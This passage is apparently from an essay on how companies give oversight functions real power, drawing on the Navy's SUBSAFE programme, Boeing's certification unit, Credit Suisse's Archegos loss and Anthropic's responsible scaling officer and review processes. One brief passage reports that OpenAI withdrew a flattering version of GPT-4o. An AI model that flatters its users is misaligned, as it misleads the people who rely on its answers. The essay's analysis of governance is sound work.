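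The tests had uncovered a serious hazard, but under that condition their results were not grounds for holding the submarine in the yard while somebody checked the other 2,855 joints. Within two months of the sinking, the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). It covers only whether a submarine can keep water out and recover if some gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors.

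SUBSAFE divides authority among three parties:

- The programme manager runs the construction or overhaul of a submarine, including its cost and schedule, and has to meet the safety requirements.
- The technical authority sets those requirements and decides whether to allow an exception.
- The safety and quality assurance office audits the work and the records.

Before a submarine goes to sea for trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official and attests that the vessel is fit to sail. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office attend, and both bodies must agree. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. Another review follows the trials, before the submarine can operate without restrictions.

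A programme manager who is running late therefore can't relax a standard to catch up. The manager has to request an exception from the technical authority, who is not responsible for the schedule. NASA separated the same powers when it set up its own technical authority after the Columbia accident.

SUBSAFE also puts the burden of proof on the people who do the work. They must produce records such as weld forms and test results, and without those there is no certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done." Instagram, by contrast, had left its staff to prove that cosmetic-surgery filters were harmful.

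Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in October 2003, it lost one, the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. The Navy had never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification. The Scorpion was not certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes the programme would not have addressed.

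At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so the improvement is far too large to be luck. However, the division of authority may not account for most of it. The programme also introduced better designs, stricter control of materials and annual training in which staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Some of the earlier losses involved the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s, and submarines would probably have become safer without the programme.

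The safety office became an independent organisation only in September 1985, more than halfway through the period in which no certified vessel was lost. Around that time, a review found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals. The power to stop a certification had not prevented this, so the Navy had to notice the decline through audits and incidents and then correct it.

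### Boeing's certification staff

Some Boeing employees formally hold an unusually strong veto because they act for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lacks the staff to carry out every safety review itself (Stars and Stripes, 2021), so it authorises a unit inside Boeing to do much of this work. The unit's members approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. If a member finds that an aircraft does not meet the rules, the aircraft should not receive the certificate it needs to fly. But Boeing pays the members, who numbered more than 1,000 by 2024.

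Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Gates reports in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary* that Boeing staff had largely hidden changes to the aircraft's flight control system from the FAA's engineers, and that the Boeing engineers who assessed the system's safety had missed its fatal flaws. A veto doesn't help if its holders haven't recognised the danger, but Boeing's own surveys suggest that those who did see a problem found it hard to object.

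Boeing surveyed the unit in November 2016, at the height of the work to certify the 737 MAX, and a whistleblower later gave Congress the results. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes responses from more than 520 members. Of those who had felt undue pressure, 80% had felt it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working both for the FAA and as Boeing's own technical experts. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive about the survey, he pointed out that 97% of employees understood how to report undue pressure.

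DeFazio and Larsen, who led the committee's investigation, also give the number who feared the consequences of reporting pressure. Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* covers the FAA's own inquiry in 2021, and Gates reports the results of Boeing's later surveys.

| Year | Who asked | Responses | Reported pressure or interference | Feared retaliation or other consequences |
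|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | Not given | 44% | 37% |
| 2021 | FAA | 32 interviews | 35% (conflicts of interest or lack of independence) | Not given |
| 2022 | A Harvard professor, for Boeing | 71% of just over 1,000 | Just under 14% | Almost 25% |

The drop after 2019 is encouraging, but the surveys did not all ask the same question, and the 35% figure represents only 11 of 32 people. More than a quarter of the unit did not respond in 2022, and frightened employees may have been more likely to stay silent. When asked whether interference had eased, 49% said yes and 45% saw no change.

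Eugene Soltes, who ran the 2022 survey, said that about 20% of employees at any large multinational fear retaliation, and that the people at Boeing who complained of interference mostly gave old examples. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer who used to work with the unit, called the result terrible. Dostert seems closer to the truth, because the unit's employees certify aircraft for the government, unlike most employees of a multinational.

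In August 2020, the FAA (2020) proposed $1.25 million in penalties over Boeing's treatment of unit members at its South Carolina plant. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that members of two teams answered to managers outside the approved structure from November 2017 to July 2019. The FAA also alleged that Boeing pressured members during the inspection of a 787-9 in February 2020, though they still did their job properly.

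Boeing reorganised the unit in 2021 to separate it from the design engineers and the business divisions, and appointed an ombudsperson for its members in 2022. Congress had also ordered an independent review. An expert panel studied more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, drew on over 250 interviews and published its conclusions in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

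The panel thought the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom Boeing furloughs first. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's certification work. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Others said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not requested. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether the reforms were working, but Boeing did not provide any.

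FAA staff also described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit's members and the FAA's own oversight team, without anyone consulting them. Such agreements bypass the unit's veto without formally removing it. To prevent this, the rules would have to require anyone who overrules a reviewer to hear the reviewer first and record the reasons. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

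In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, when the panel was still at work. Most were quality-control failures, some connected with the door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. But the FAA also found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply. The proposed fines were the largest the law allowed, but they totalled far less than the price of one 737 MAX.

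Schedule pressure also affected Boeing employees outside the unit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) described a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees in which only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The Senate Commerce Committee pointed to continuing reports of undue pressure and to the FAA's agreement to set measurable criteria before returning this work to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) says it found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it returned the task to Boeing in full on July 20, 2026.

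The alternating weeks were a good test because the same factories were building the same aircraft throughout. But everyone at Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and the test measured the quality of the aircraft, not whether a member of the unit could refuse to sign off on a plane without being punished for it later.

### Objections to vetoes

A veto causes delay whenever the reviewer is slow, and a reviewer who dislikes a project could block it by never finishing the review. OpenAI guards against this by allowing its leadership to decide without waiting for the safety advisory group. But vetoes don't have to be slow. The German bank's risk managers usually answered within a day or two, and 89% of applications never went to them.

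A launch review takes longer, so the company should set a deadline and decide what happens if the team misses it. If the launch then goes ahead automatically, silence counts as consent again, and the company can avoid a veto by understaffing the team. It is safer to send the case to the named superior or the board, with whatever evidence the team has gathered. Some delays are worthwhile, as delaying the submarine Thresher would have been for the Navy.

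Vetoes may also make line managers careless, because somebody else is now responsible for catching their mistakes. At the German bank, people blamed excessive defaults on risk management rather than on the officers who had proposed the loans. Berg cites experiments by Falk and Kosfeld suggesting that people try less hard when they feel controlled. Berg also cites research by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers responded to risk controls by inflating the subjective parts of their assessments.

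At the bank, this drawback was smaller than the benefit, since defaults fell by more than half despite any loss of effort. The company can also reduce the drawback. In SUBSAFE, the programme manager personally attests that the submarine is fit to sail, so the other two signatories do not take over that responsibility. A company could likewise make project managers sign for the safety of their own products and count later accidents in their appraisals.

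The remaining worry is that a veto makes its holder timid. Giving advice is easy, but someone who must either approve a launch or stop it may let a doubtful one through to avoid conflict. Internal auditors did something similar in the experiment by Norman and colleagues, giving lower risk ratings when they reported to the audience with more power to act on them.

It helps to give the reviewer an option short of outright refusal. Under SUBSAFE, an engineer can hold up certification until somebody has dealt with a particular problem, which is much easier than declaring a submarine unfit. Refusing also gets easier with practice, so a safety officer who has never refused anything may find the first refusal very hard, unlike a risk manager who turns down one mortgage in five.

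Reviewers can also be too cautious, since they take the blame for accidents and get no credit for good products. The German bank dealt with this through an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications. Such a quota is reasonable with thousands of loans, but with ten launches a year it could force the team to approve a dangerous one. For rare decisions, an appeal to the board is a better way to correct a bad refusal.

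### Matching the right to the decision

An oversight function can hold different rights over different decisions. If the company can undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, it is probably enough to require the function's sign-off but allow an override. OpenAI decided within days to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o, although it could not undo what the chatbot had already told people. If the harm would be severe and permanent, or would fall mainly on people outside the company, the function should have a veto that only the board can lift.

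A veto without appeal suits conditions that the company can define in advance and check against evidence, such as the strength of a drug or the soundness of a weld. It works poorly for deciding whether a product is good for its users. Sensible people will disagree about that, and an officer with the last word on it would in effect be running the company. On such questions, the officer should be able to stop a launch until the board has heard both sides.

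## Guaranteeing access to information and a route past a blocked manager

The credit risk managers at Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, could veto any deal that exposed the bank to unacceptable credit losses. From the summer of 2020 they worried about a client, Archegos Capital Management, which had far exceeded its risk limits. They asked for more collateral and took the matter to a committee, but they never forced a decision. In March 2021 Archegos defaulted, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulator, describes the veto in its *Final Notice* (2023), in which it fined two of the bank's subsidiaries £87 million.

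An oversight function cannot veto a decision it does not know about. If a product team discloses a launch only the day before, in a file it prepared itself, the safety officer must either approve it on trust or cause an embarrassing delay. Even if an analyst sees the danger in time, their manager may prefer not to pursue it. The function therefore needs a right to information, and analysts need a way to raise concerns without going through their manager.

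### Access rights

Most oversight staff may ask the business for information. But the business then decides how quickly to reply and how much to include, so the function's charter should be more specific:

- The function can open any record and interview any employee, without the business's permission and without a manager in the room.
- The business has to notify the function when it starts planning a decision that needs review, and again if the plan changes.
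- The function can order tests, and the business has to supply the people and equipment.
- The function can hire outside experts of its own choice at the company's expense, and it receives their findings first.

The right to records has to include the systems that hold the data. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a special committee of directors commissioned from a law firm, describes credit risk managers who lacked this access. Their software showed a client's total holdings but not the individual positions, so they could not run their own stress tests and had to ask Prime Services Risk, a team inside the business they were checking. In February 2021 the bank's engineers told the head of Prime Services Risk that Archegos would owe $3 billion more collateral under the rules that already covered its other account. The investigators found no evidence that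 the credit risk managers ever saw this figure, although the managers had repeatedly asked for a similar comparison. With direct access, they could have asked the engineers for it.

Companies may hesitate to give more people access to sensitive files. Credit Suisse kept clients' confidential finances from Prime Services Risk, in case traders exploited them, but let the credit risk managers see them. A company that fears leaks can likewise limit access to named reviewers and log what they open.

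The function needs early notice because objections become harder to act on as a launch approaches. The review period should start only when the function has a complete file, and the company should not announce a date or sign a contract before the review ends. The function also needs notice of renewals. In August 2020 the credit risk managers insisted that Archegos could not expand its bets on rising shares without posting more collateral. Two weeks later the business renewed six existing bets, worth $78 million, for two years on the old terms. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the credit risk managers about the renewals.

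Without the power to order tests, reviewers have to accept the business's own analysis, as NASA's safety staff did before the Columbia accident. The board should approve a budget for tests and experts in advance, so that reviewers do not need an executive's approval for each one. Sometimes the experts already work for the company. Credit Suisse had a team that specialised in losses from defaulting clients, but nobody asked it to assess Archegos as a whole.

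### Building the escalation route

An escalation right lets a function take a matter to a higher body without its manager's consent. Using it takes some courage, because an analyst who goes over a manager's head implies that the manager is wrong and still has to work with them afterward. Written triggers make this easier. If every breach left open for five days must go to the chief risk officer, the analyst who sends it is only following the rules. But some concerns can't be measured against a threshold, such as the unease of OpenAI's testers about GPT-4o, so the function also needs the right to escalate on judgement alone.

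Each level needs a named recipient, a deputy for when that person is away, and a time limit. Without a time limit, a manager can block an objection without rejecting it, by suggesting another meeting next week. The table shows how a company might handle a dispute over whether a product needs another safety test.

| Who decides | Time allowed | What happens if they do not decide |
|---|---|---|
| The heads of product and safety together | Two working days | The dispute goes to the chief executive |
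| The chief executive | Three working days | It goes to the chair of the board's risk committee |
| The risk committee, which its chair can call at short notice | Five working days | The launch stays on hold |

The launch should stay on hold until the dispute is resolved, or the business can win by prolonging it. For an activity already under way, such as lending to a client, a hold means not expanding it. In a few cases, such as software that monitors hospital patients, stopping would itself be dangerous, so the company has to define a safe holding state beforehand.

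The board's committee should also meet the head of the function regularly without executives present. These meetings need fixed dates so that an auditor whom management has told to change a finding can mention it without requesting a special meeting, which would alert the chief executive. Directors should occasionally meet more junior staff as well. At Credit Suisse, a private session with the group's chief risk officer would have revealed nothing about Archegos, because that officer did not recall hearing of the client until two days before the default.

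Some oversight functions also receive reports from other employees, such as those sent through Anthropic's channel for suspected breaches of its scaling policy. A report about the head of the function needs to go directly to someone else, such as a named independent director, because the head might read it first in a shared inbox.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos if the shares rose and Archegos paid the bank if they fell. The bank bought the shares to cover its side of the bet. If they fell and Archegos could not pay, the bank would bear the loss.

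The bank's protection was the collateral, or margin, that Archegos posted. In 2019 the bank cut its standard margin on these swaps from an average of about 20% of a position's value to 7.5%, and it calculated the amount only once, at the start. On a $100 million position, Archegos would post $7.5 million. If the shares then doubled in price, the position would be worth $200 million, and the same $7.5 million would be less than 4% of it.

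The credit risk managers had set two limits for Archegos. One capped potential exposure, a statistical estimate of how much the bank could lose if the client defaulted. The other capped the loss after a severe market crash, net of margin. The committee that reviewed Archegos in September 2020 and March 2021 received the figures below.

| Month | Potential exposure (limit: $20 million) | Loss in a severe crash (limit: $250 million) |
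|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | $395 million | $921 million |
| December 2020 | $31 million | $345 million |
| January 2021 | $476 million | $1,460 million |

Archegos had started to breach the first limit regularly in spring 2020, and from mid-July it breached the second almost every week. The credit risk analyst who covered Archegos emailed Prime Services Risk, which proposed a new way of setting margin but never introduced it. The bank's rules required the investment bank's chief risk officer to sign off on any breach of the crash limit above $125 million, and the global chief credit officer to sign off on any above $1 billion. But a sign-off did not oblige anyone to end the breach by a particular date. A time limit would have sent the matter higher each time the promised fix did not arrive.

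At the end of August, the head of Prime Services Risk asked to judge Archegos by a milder test, in which shares in developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%. The credit risk managers agreed. Even under the milder test, Archegos was at nearly twice its limit. The bank needed a rule that nobody could change the test or the limit for a client in breach without approval from the next level up, and that the approver must see the results of both tests.

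On September 3 the analyst wrote to a supervisor that Prime Services Risk was no longer reliable. Experienced people had left, and its new head was a salesperson who was still learning the job and had previously handled the bank's relationship with Archegos. The supervisor agreed, but they went back to the same team and were told it was making progress. Because their concern was about that team, the rules should have given them someone else to report it to, such as the group's chief risk officer, and a deadline for a written reply.

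They did get Archegos onto the agenda of a new committee of senior business and risk executives, which the bank had created after losing $214 million on another hedge fund. The committee first met on September 29. According to the minutes, it decided to "revisit the counterparty at a future meeting" but set no date for doing so and no deadline for ending the breaches. One member later said the committee had no real power.

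The committee's terms helped keep the matter within the committee, because they provided for escalation to the head of the investment bank only if members could not agree. The members agreed, and nobody challenged the joint list of remedies that Prime Services Risk and the credit risk managers had brought. An escalation rule based on the size and age of a breach would have applied despite the agreement.

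Such a rule did exist in Britain, where the bank recorded the swaps. Its British subsidiary had a separate limit for losses in a wider market crisis, and Archegos's breach would have become reportable to the subsidiary's risk committee on October 6. On October 2 the bank temporarily raised the limit to $900 million, which ended the breach. The Prudential Regulation Authority found no evidence that senior risk managers saw the drawbacks that the British credit risk team had identified. The committee heard about the new limit but did not discuss it. If a client is already in breach, a proposal to raise its limit should go to the committee that would have received the breach report, with any objections attached, and that committee should decide.

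The executive who approved the increase was chief risk officer of both the British subsidiary and the investment bank, and co-chaired the new oversight committee. A warning sent to all three offices would have reached the same person. Each level of an escalation route should have a different recipient.

In February 2021 the credit risk managers asked for about $1 billion more margin. The head of Prime Services Risk objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million. A senior credit risk manager wrote to the investment bank's chief risk officer about the growing exposure, but added that there were no acute concerns about Archegos itself. The next committee meeting was three weeks away. Under the route described above, the refusal to seek the full $1 billion would have counted as a dispute, so the business could not have added to Archegos's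 positions and someone senior would have had to decide within days.

By the meeting on March 8, Archegos held positions worth about $21 billion at the bank, four times as much as the next-largest client on the same desk. The committee discussed six clients in 90 minutes. It decided to move Archegos within a couple of weeks to a system that recalculated margin as prices changed. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for $250 million. The bank's own proposal under the new system required about $1.3 billion, and nobody could later recall where the $250 million figure came from. The committee put the head of Prime Services Risk in charge.

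The deadline passed and the bank never collected the $250 million. Between March 11 and 19 it paid Archegos $2.4 billion in surplus collateral that had built up as its shares rose. The contract required these payments, but it also let the bank demand more margin at three days' notice. A missed deadline should have gone automatically to the head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer, and the bank should have made that demand unless they decided otherwise. Instead, the business let Archegos add $1.48 billion of net bets on rising shares in the two weeks before the default.

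The share prices fell sharply in the week of March 22. On the evening of March 24, Archegos told the bank that it could not meet the next day's demand for collateral. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both said they did not remember hearing of the client before then. Archegos had appeared once in the board's papers, on page 47 of an appendix.

### Would better escalation have prevented the loss?

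Credit Suisse's investigators declined to speculate about how much the bank would have saved by acting earlier. An extra $3 billion of margin would have covered more than half of the loss, if Archegos had agreed to post it. If Archegos had refused and moved its business elsewhere, the bank would have had less to lose. But better margin rules did not protect every lender. Archegos had told Credit Suisse that its other lenders already adjusted their margin as conditions changed, yet Nomura lost about $2.9 billion and Morgan Stanley about $1 billion.

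Senior people might also have heard the warning and done nothing. The investigators thought the bank's committees were adequately structured and mainly blamed incompetence and a weak risk culture. Much of this is plausible, since several executives saw the figures and did not act. However, the Prudential Regulation Authority describes a November 2021 review in which the bank's internal auditors found that the oversight committee was not adequately designed. The investigators also worked for the bank's directors, who stood to benefit from the finding that nobody had told the board. I think the auditors are closer to the truth about the committee, because a committee that escalates concerns only when its members disagree is badly designed, however competent they are.

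### Too many warnings or too few

Credit Suisse already circulated a great many warnings, so sending the board more would not obviously have helped. In October 2020 its internal auditors counted 180 open limit breaches caused by new trades or changes in collateral, which were 47 days old on average, and 824 caused by market movements, which were 100 days old on average. A board committee would have needed almost 17 hours to spend one minute on each. Archegos appeared in the papers of four risk committees 45 times in 2020 and 2021, but in the minutes of only eight meetings. The figures were often four to six weeks old.

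A shorter list did not solve the problem either. The two heads of the business received a weekly report on four to six clients that needed attention. Archegos was on it from November 2019 until the default, yet both said they were not particularly familiar with the client. The report did not require them to decide anything. An escalated matter should therefore come with a question that the recipient must answer by a set date.

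Numerical triggers can keep the number of these questions manageable. For example, a breach could go to the head of the division once a client has been at more than twice its limit for five working days, and to the chair of the board's risk committee after ten. Small or brief breaches would stay with the analysts. Archegos's projected loss in a crash was $604 million on July 15, 2020, against its limit of $250 million, and it rose to more than $800 million the following week. Under this rule, the chair would have heard about the breach by the end of July, almost eight months before the default.

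Such thresholds are easy to choose with hindsight. A company designing its own can test them on last year's records by counting how many matters would have reached the board. If there are 200, the thresholds may be too low, or the company may have set limits that its staff routinely ignore. It should correct those limits at a scheduled review, because a change made during a breach is hard to distinguish from an attempt to excuse the breach.

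After the default, Credit Suisse began to introduce a stricter trigger. Breaches of the potential exposure limit above $10 million would go to the bank's top executives if nobody had fixed them within five days, and then to the board's risk committee. The same would apply to temporary increases in the limit, so managers could no longer use them to avoid a report. A thousand open breaches might well have flooded the board with reports, so the rule depends on staff fixing most breaches within the five days, which the deadline gives them a reason to do.

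Triggers depend on reliable figures. Staff at Credit Suisse had distrusted the potential exposure figures since a change of model in January 2020, and they often spent weeks checking alarming ones. In February 2021, the bank confirmed that Archegos's figures were valid under its model. A disputed figure should count toward a trigger until someone shows it is wrong, because otherwise the dispute becomes another way to delay.

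But the doubts about the model had some basis. On March 5, 2021, three weeks before the default, the model put the bank's potential exposure to Archegos at about $220,000, far below the limit, which the bank had by then raised to $50 million. A trigger that relied on this measure alone would have switched off. It is safer to use at least two measures, and to keep an escalated matter open until the person who received it agrees to close it.

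Some reports must go to the top whether or not anyone has raised an alarm. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net, points out that American rules require the board or chief executive of a swap-dealing unit to review a quarterly risk report. Quarterly reports would be too slow for a fund that collapsed within a week, but Archegos had been over its limits for most of the previous year.

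## Judging the responsible scaling officer at Anthropic

At Credit Suisse, the analyst who worried about Archegos could not get anyone senior to end the breaches. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has avoided that weakness by choosing co-founders for its main internal oversight post, the responsible scaling officer (RSO). The RSO is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, such as the risk that one helps somebody make a biological weapon.

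Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, gives the officer six duties:

- Propose updates to the policy when it needs them.
- Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
- Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
- Oversee the policy's implementation, including whether it gets sufficient resources.
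- Receive and deal with reports that the company may have broken the policy.
- Make judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The second duty gives the officer real power on paper, since a launch that needs the officer's approval cannot go ahead by default. But Anthropic does not define which decisions are "relevant", and the sixth duty leaves that question to the officer.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme has separate groups set the standard, meet it and audit compliance. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer does some of all three. The board has to approve any change to the policy, which limits the officer's power to relax a rule, but nobody has to approve the officer's interpretation of a rule.

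Refusing a launch also became harder to justify in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Under the previous version, the company committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, so the officer could refuse by pointing to a missing one. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if one developer paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. The company therefore has to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks, and an officer who disagrees can offer only a different judgement. Firm rules still apply in some situations. For example, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

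*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. That is reasonable, because a rule the company would have dropped under pressure was worth less to the officer than it appeared. But the officer's job now relies more on judgement, so the officer needs more independence than before.

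### How a risk report gets approved

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models and safeguards every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the company's position as of July 15. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary by Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, the report runs to 186 pages and includes an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than any Anthropic had released.

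Under the policy, Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft of such a report. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer. Together they make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

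They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from the shareholders that helps select the board. Including the feedback is a good rule because directors who see only a finished report cannot tell whether the company's own experts found it convincing. But the directors receive these documents after the decision, so their usual role is to question it or try to reverse it.

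The report covers models that are already public on the coverage date, so it is not a launch review. Anthropic does not publish a new report with each release, but if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion.

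So the officer's power over a particular launch comes mainly from the second duty, and the policy sets no procedure for using it. It does not specify what evidence the officer must receive, how long the officer has to study it or who records the answer. The August report has a section on how Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, so the company has at least some procedure outside the policy. The board must approve changes to the policy, but that requirement may not protect a procedure described elsewhere.

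Outsiders have reviewed some of what the two executives approve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the February 2026 report's section on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey about model use that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

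A weak argument can still have a true conclusion, so this does not show that Anthropic misjudged the risk. It does suggest that two senior signatures do not guarantee a rigorous report. The internal comments would help explain what went wrong. If employees raised the same objections as METR, the review worked and the executives overrode it. If nobody did, the company needs better or less deferential reviewers.

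### When the officer and the chief executive disagree

Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model and the officer thinks its safeguards are too weak. The policy has no rule for this. The most natural reading, which the second duty supports, is that both must approve, so the officer's refusal stops the release. But a chief executive could argue that they share one decision and that the more senior person settles a tie.

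The officer's refusal would then amount to advice. Even on the stricter reading, the refusal might not last, because the policy does not prevent the chief executive from appointing a different officer. The policy also does not give the officer an explicit right to take the dispute to the board.

A disagreement about a model already in use would be harder still. If new tests convinced the officer that Anthropic should stop using an internal model for some of its research, but the chief executive disagreed, there would be no joint decision and employees would presumably keep using the model. The policy needs a default for this case as well as for launches.

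A short amendment could solve most of this. If either executive refused approval, the release would be put on hold, and the board would have to hear from both and decide within a fixed number of days. A model already in use would stay within its existing limits in the meantime, unless the officer judged that it posed an urgent danger. The trust would receive the officer's reasons in the officer's own words.

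Anthropic can hold back models when its chief executive wants to. On November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is costly for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and it counts in favour of Amodei's judgement. But it is little evidence about the officer's leverage, which depends on what would happen if the officer wanted a pause and Amodei did not.

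### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, in addition to the two executives' approval, if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead with a risky release. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that a company's own model adds little to the danger because rivals already offer something similar.

This is a sensible place for a second approval, since every developer can make the argument at once. Each of five companies could point to the other four, and all five could release models that none would have released alone. But the policy does not say who decides whether the argument played a "major" role. That decision probably falls to the officer, who would lose the final say by answering yes. It would be safer to send any report that relies on the argument to the board and the trust, and let them decide how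 much it matters.

The trust's approval carries some weight because the trust can change the board. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to list its shares. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A trustee who wanted to resist the founders would therefore need support from employees.

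Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its recent appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, fits that description. Bernanke knows a great deal about financial crises and running a powerful institution, but would need help to judge whether a test of a model's capabilities was sound.

Since April 29, 2026, version 3.2 of the policy has let the trust request an external review of all or part of a risk report and approve the reviewers. It also requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks it should do so next time at the latest. But the trust had held this power for less than four months, and one unused opportunity is not much evidence that the trustees are passive.

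METR did review part of that report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions. Those terms still fall short of the policy's standard for formal external reviews, under which reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential. METR expected different terms for future work.

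A formal review is required when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition. This is good design because a concerned party doesn't need the others to agree.

The first condition is less clear. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which can mean that AI is helping to double the pace of progress. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, but it based this on "what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In a document published a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet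 the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

Both statements can be true, since one concerns the company's progress and the other a single model. But they leave it unclear whether the next risk report covers a highly capable model and therefore needs an outside review. The officer makes such judgement calls. The trust can avoid the ambiguity by requesting a review anyway, which makes its April power more valuable than it first appears.

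External reviewers also see the report late, after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They receive it within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to have them finish their review before the board and the trust conduct theirs, and may later require this.

### Reporting a breach of the policy

An engineer who thinks a team skipped a required safety test can report it anonymously or by name. The policy guarantees at least two possible recipients, including the responsible scaling officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document its findings and protect the engineer from retaliation.

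The board receives an update on these reports every quarter, including reports that the company could not substantiate. The unsubstantiated reports matter because several weak complaints about the same team may reveal a problem that no single complaint proves. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

Anthropic's original process directed anonymous reports to the responsible scaling officer. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, analysed the detailed policy that Anthropic had published by December 2025. Employees and board members could use it, and apparently so could research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service. AIWI stressed that the policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy,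 so it was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic said it dealt with other misconduct under policies it had not published.

Anthropic introduced a revised version internally in February 2026 and published it in March. According to Anthropic, the revision added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route is useful because many people who notice a possible problem are not sure it breaks a rule, and a formal complaint about a colleague is a big step to take on a guess.

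If a complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. But the officer is responsible for implementing the policy, so a complaint that a team skipped a test is also partly a complaint that the officer failed to prevent it. If an employee describes only what the team did, the report would not have to reach a director until the quarterly update. It would be simpler to let employees send any report directly to a named independent director.

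Anonymity also has limits. If only four people knew that a team had skipped a test, a report about it will not stay anonymous for long. In such cases, protection from retaliation matters more than software that hides the sender's name.

### Who else can check the officer's work

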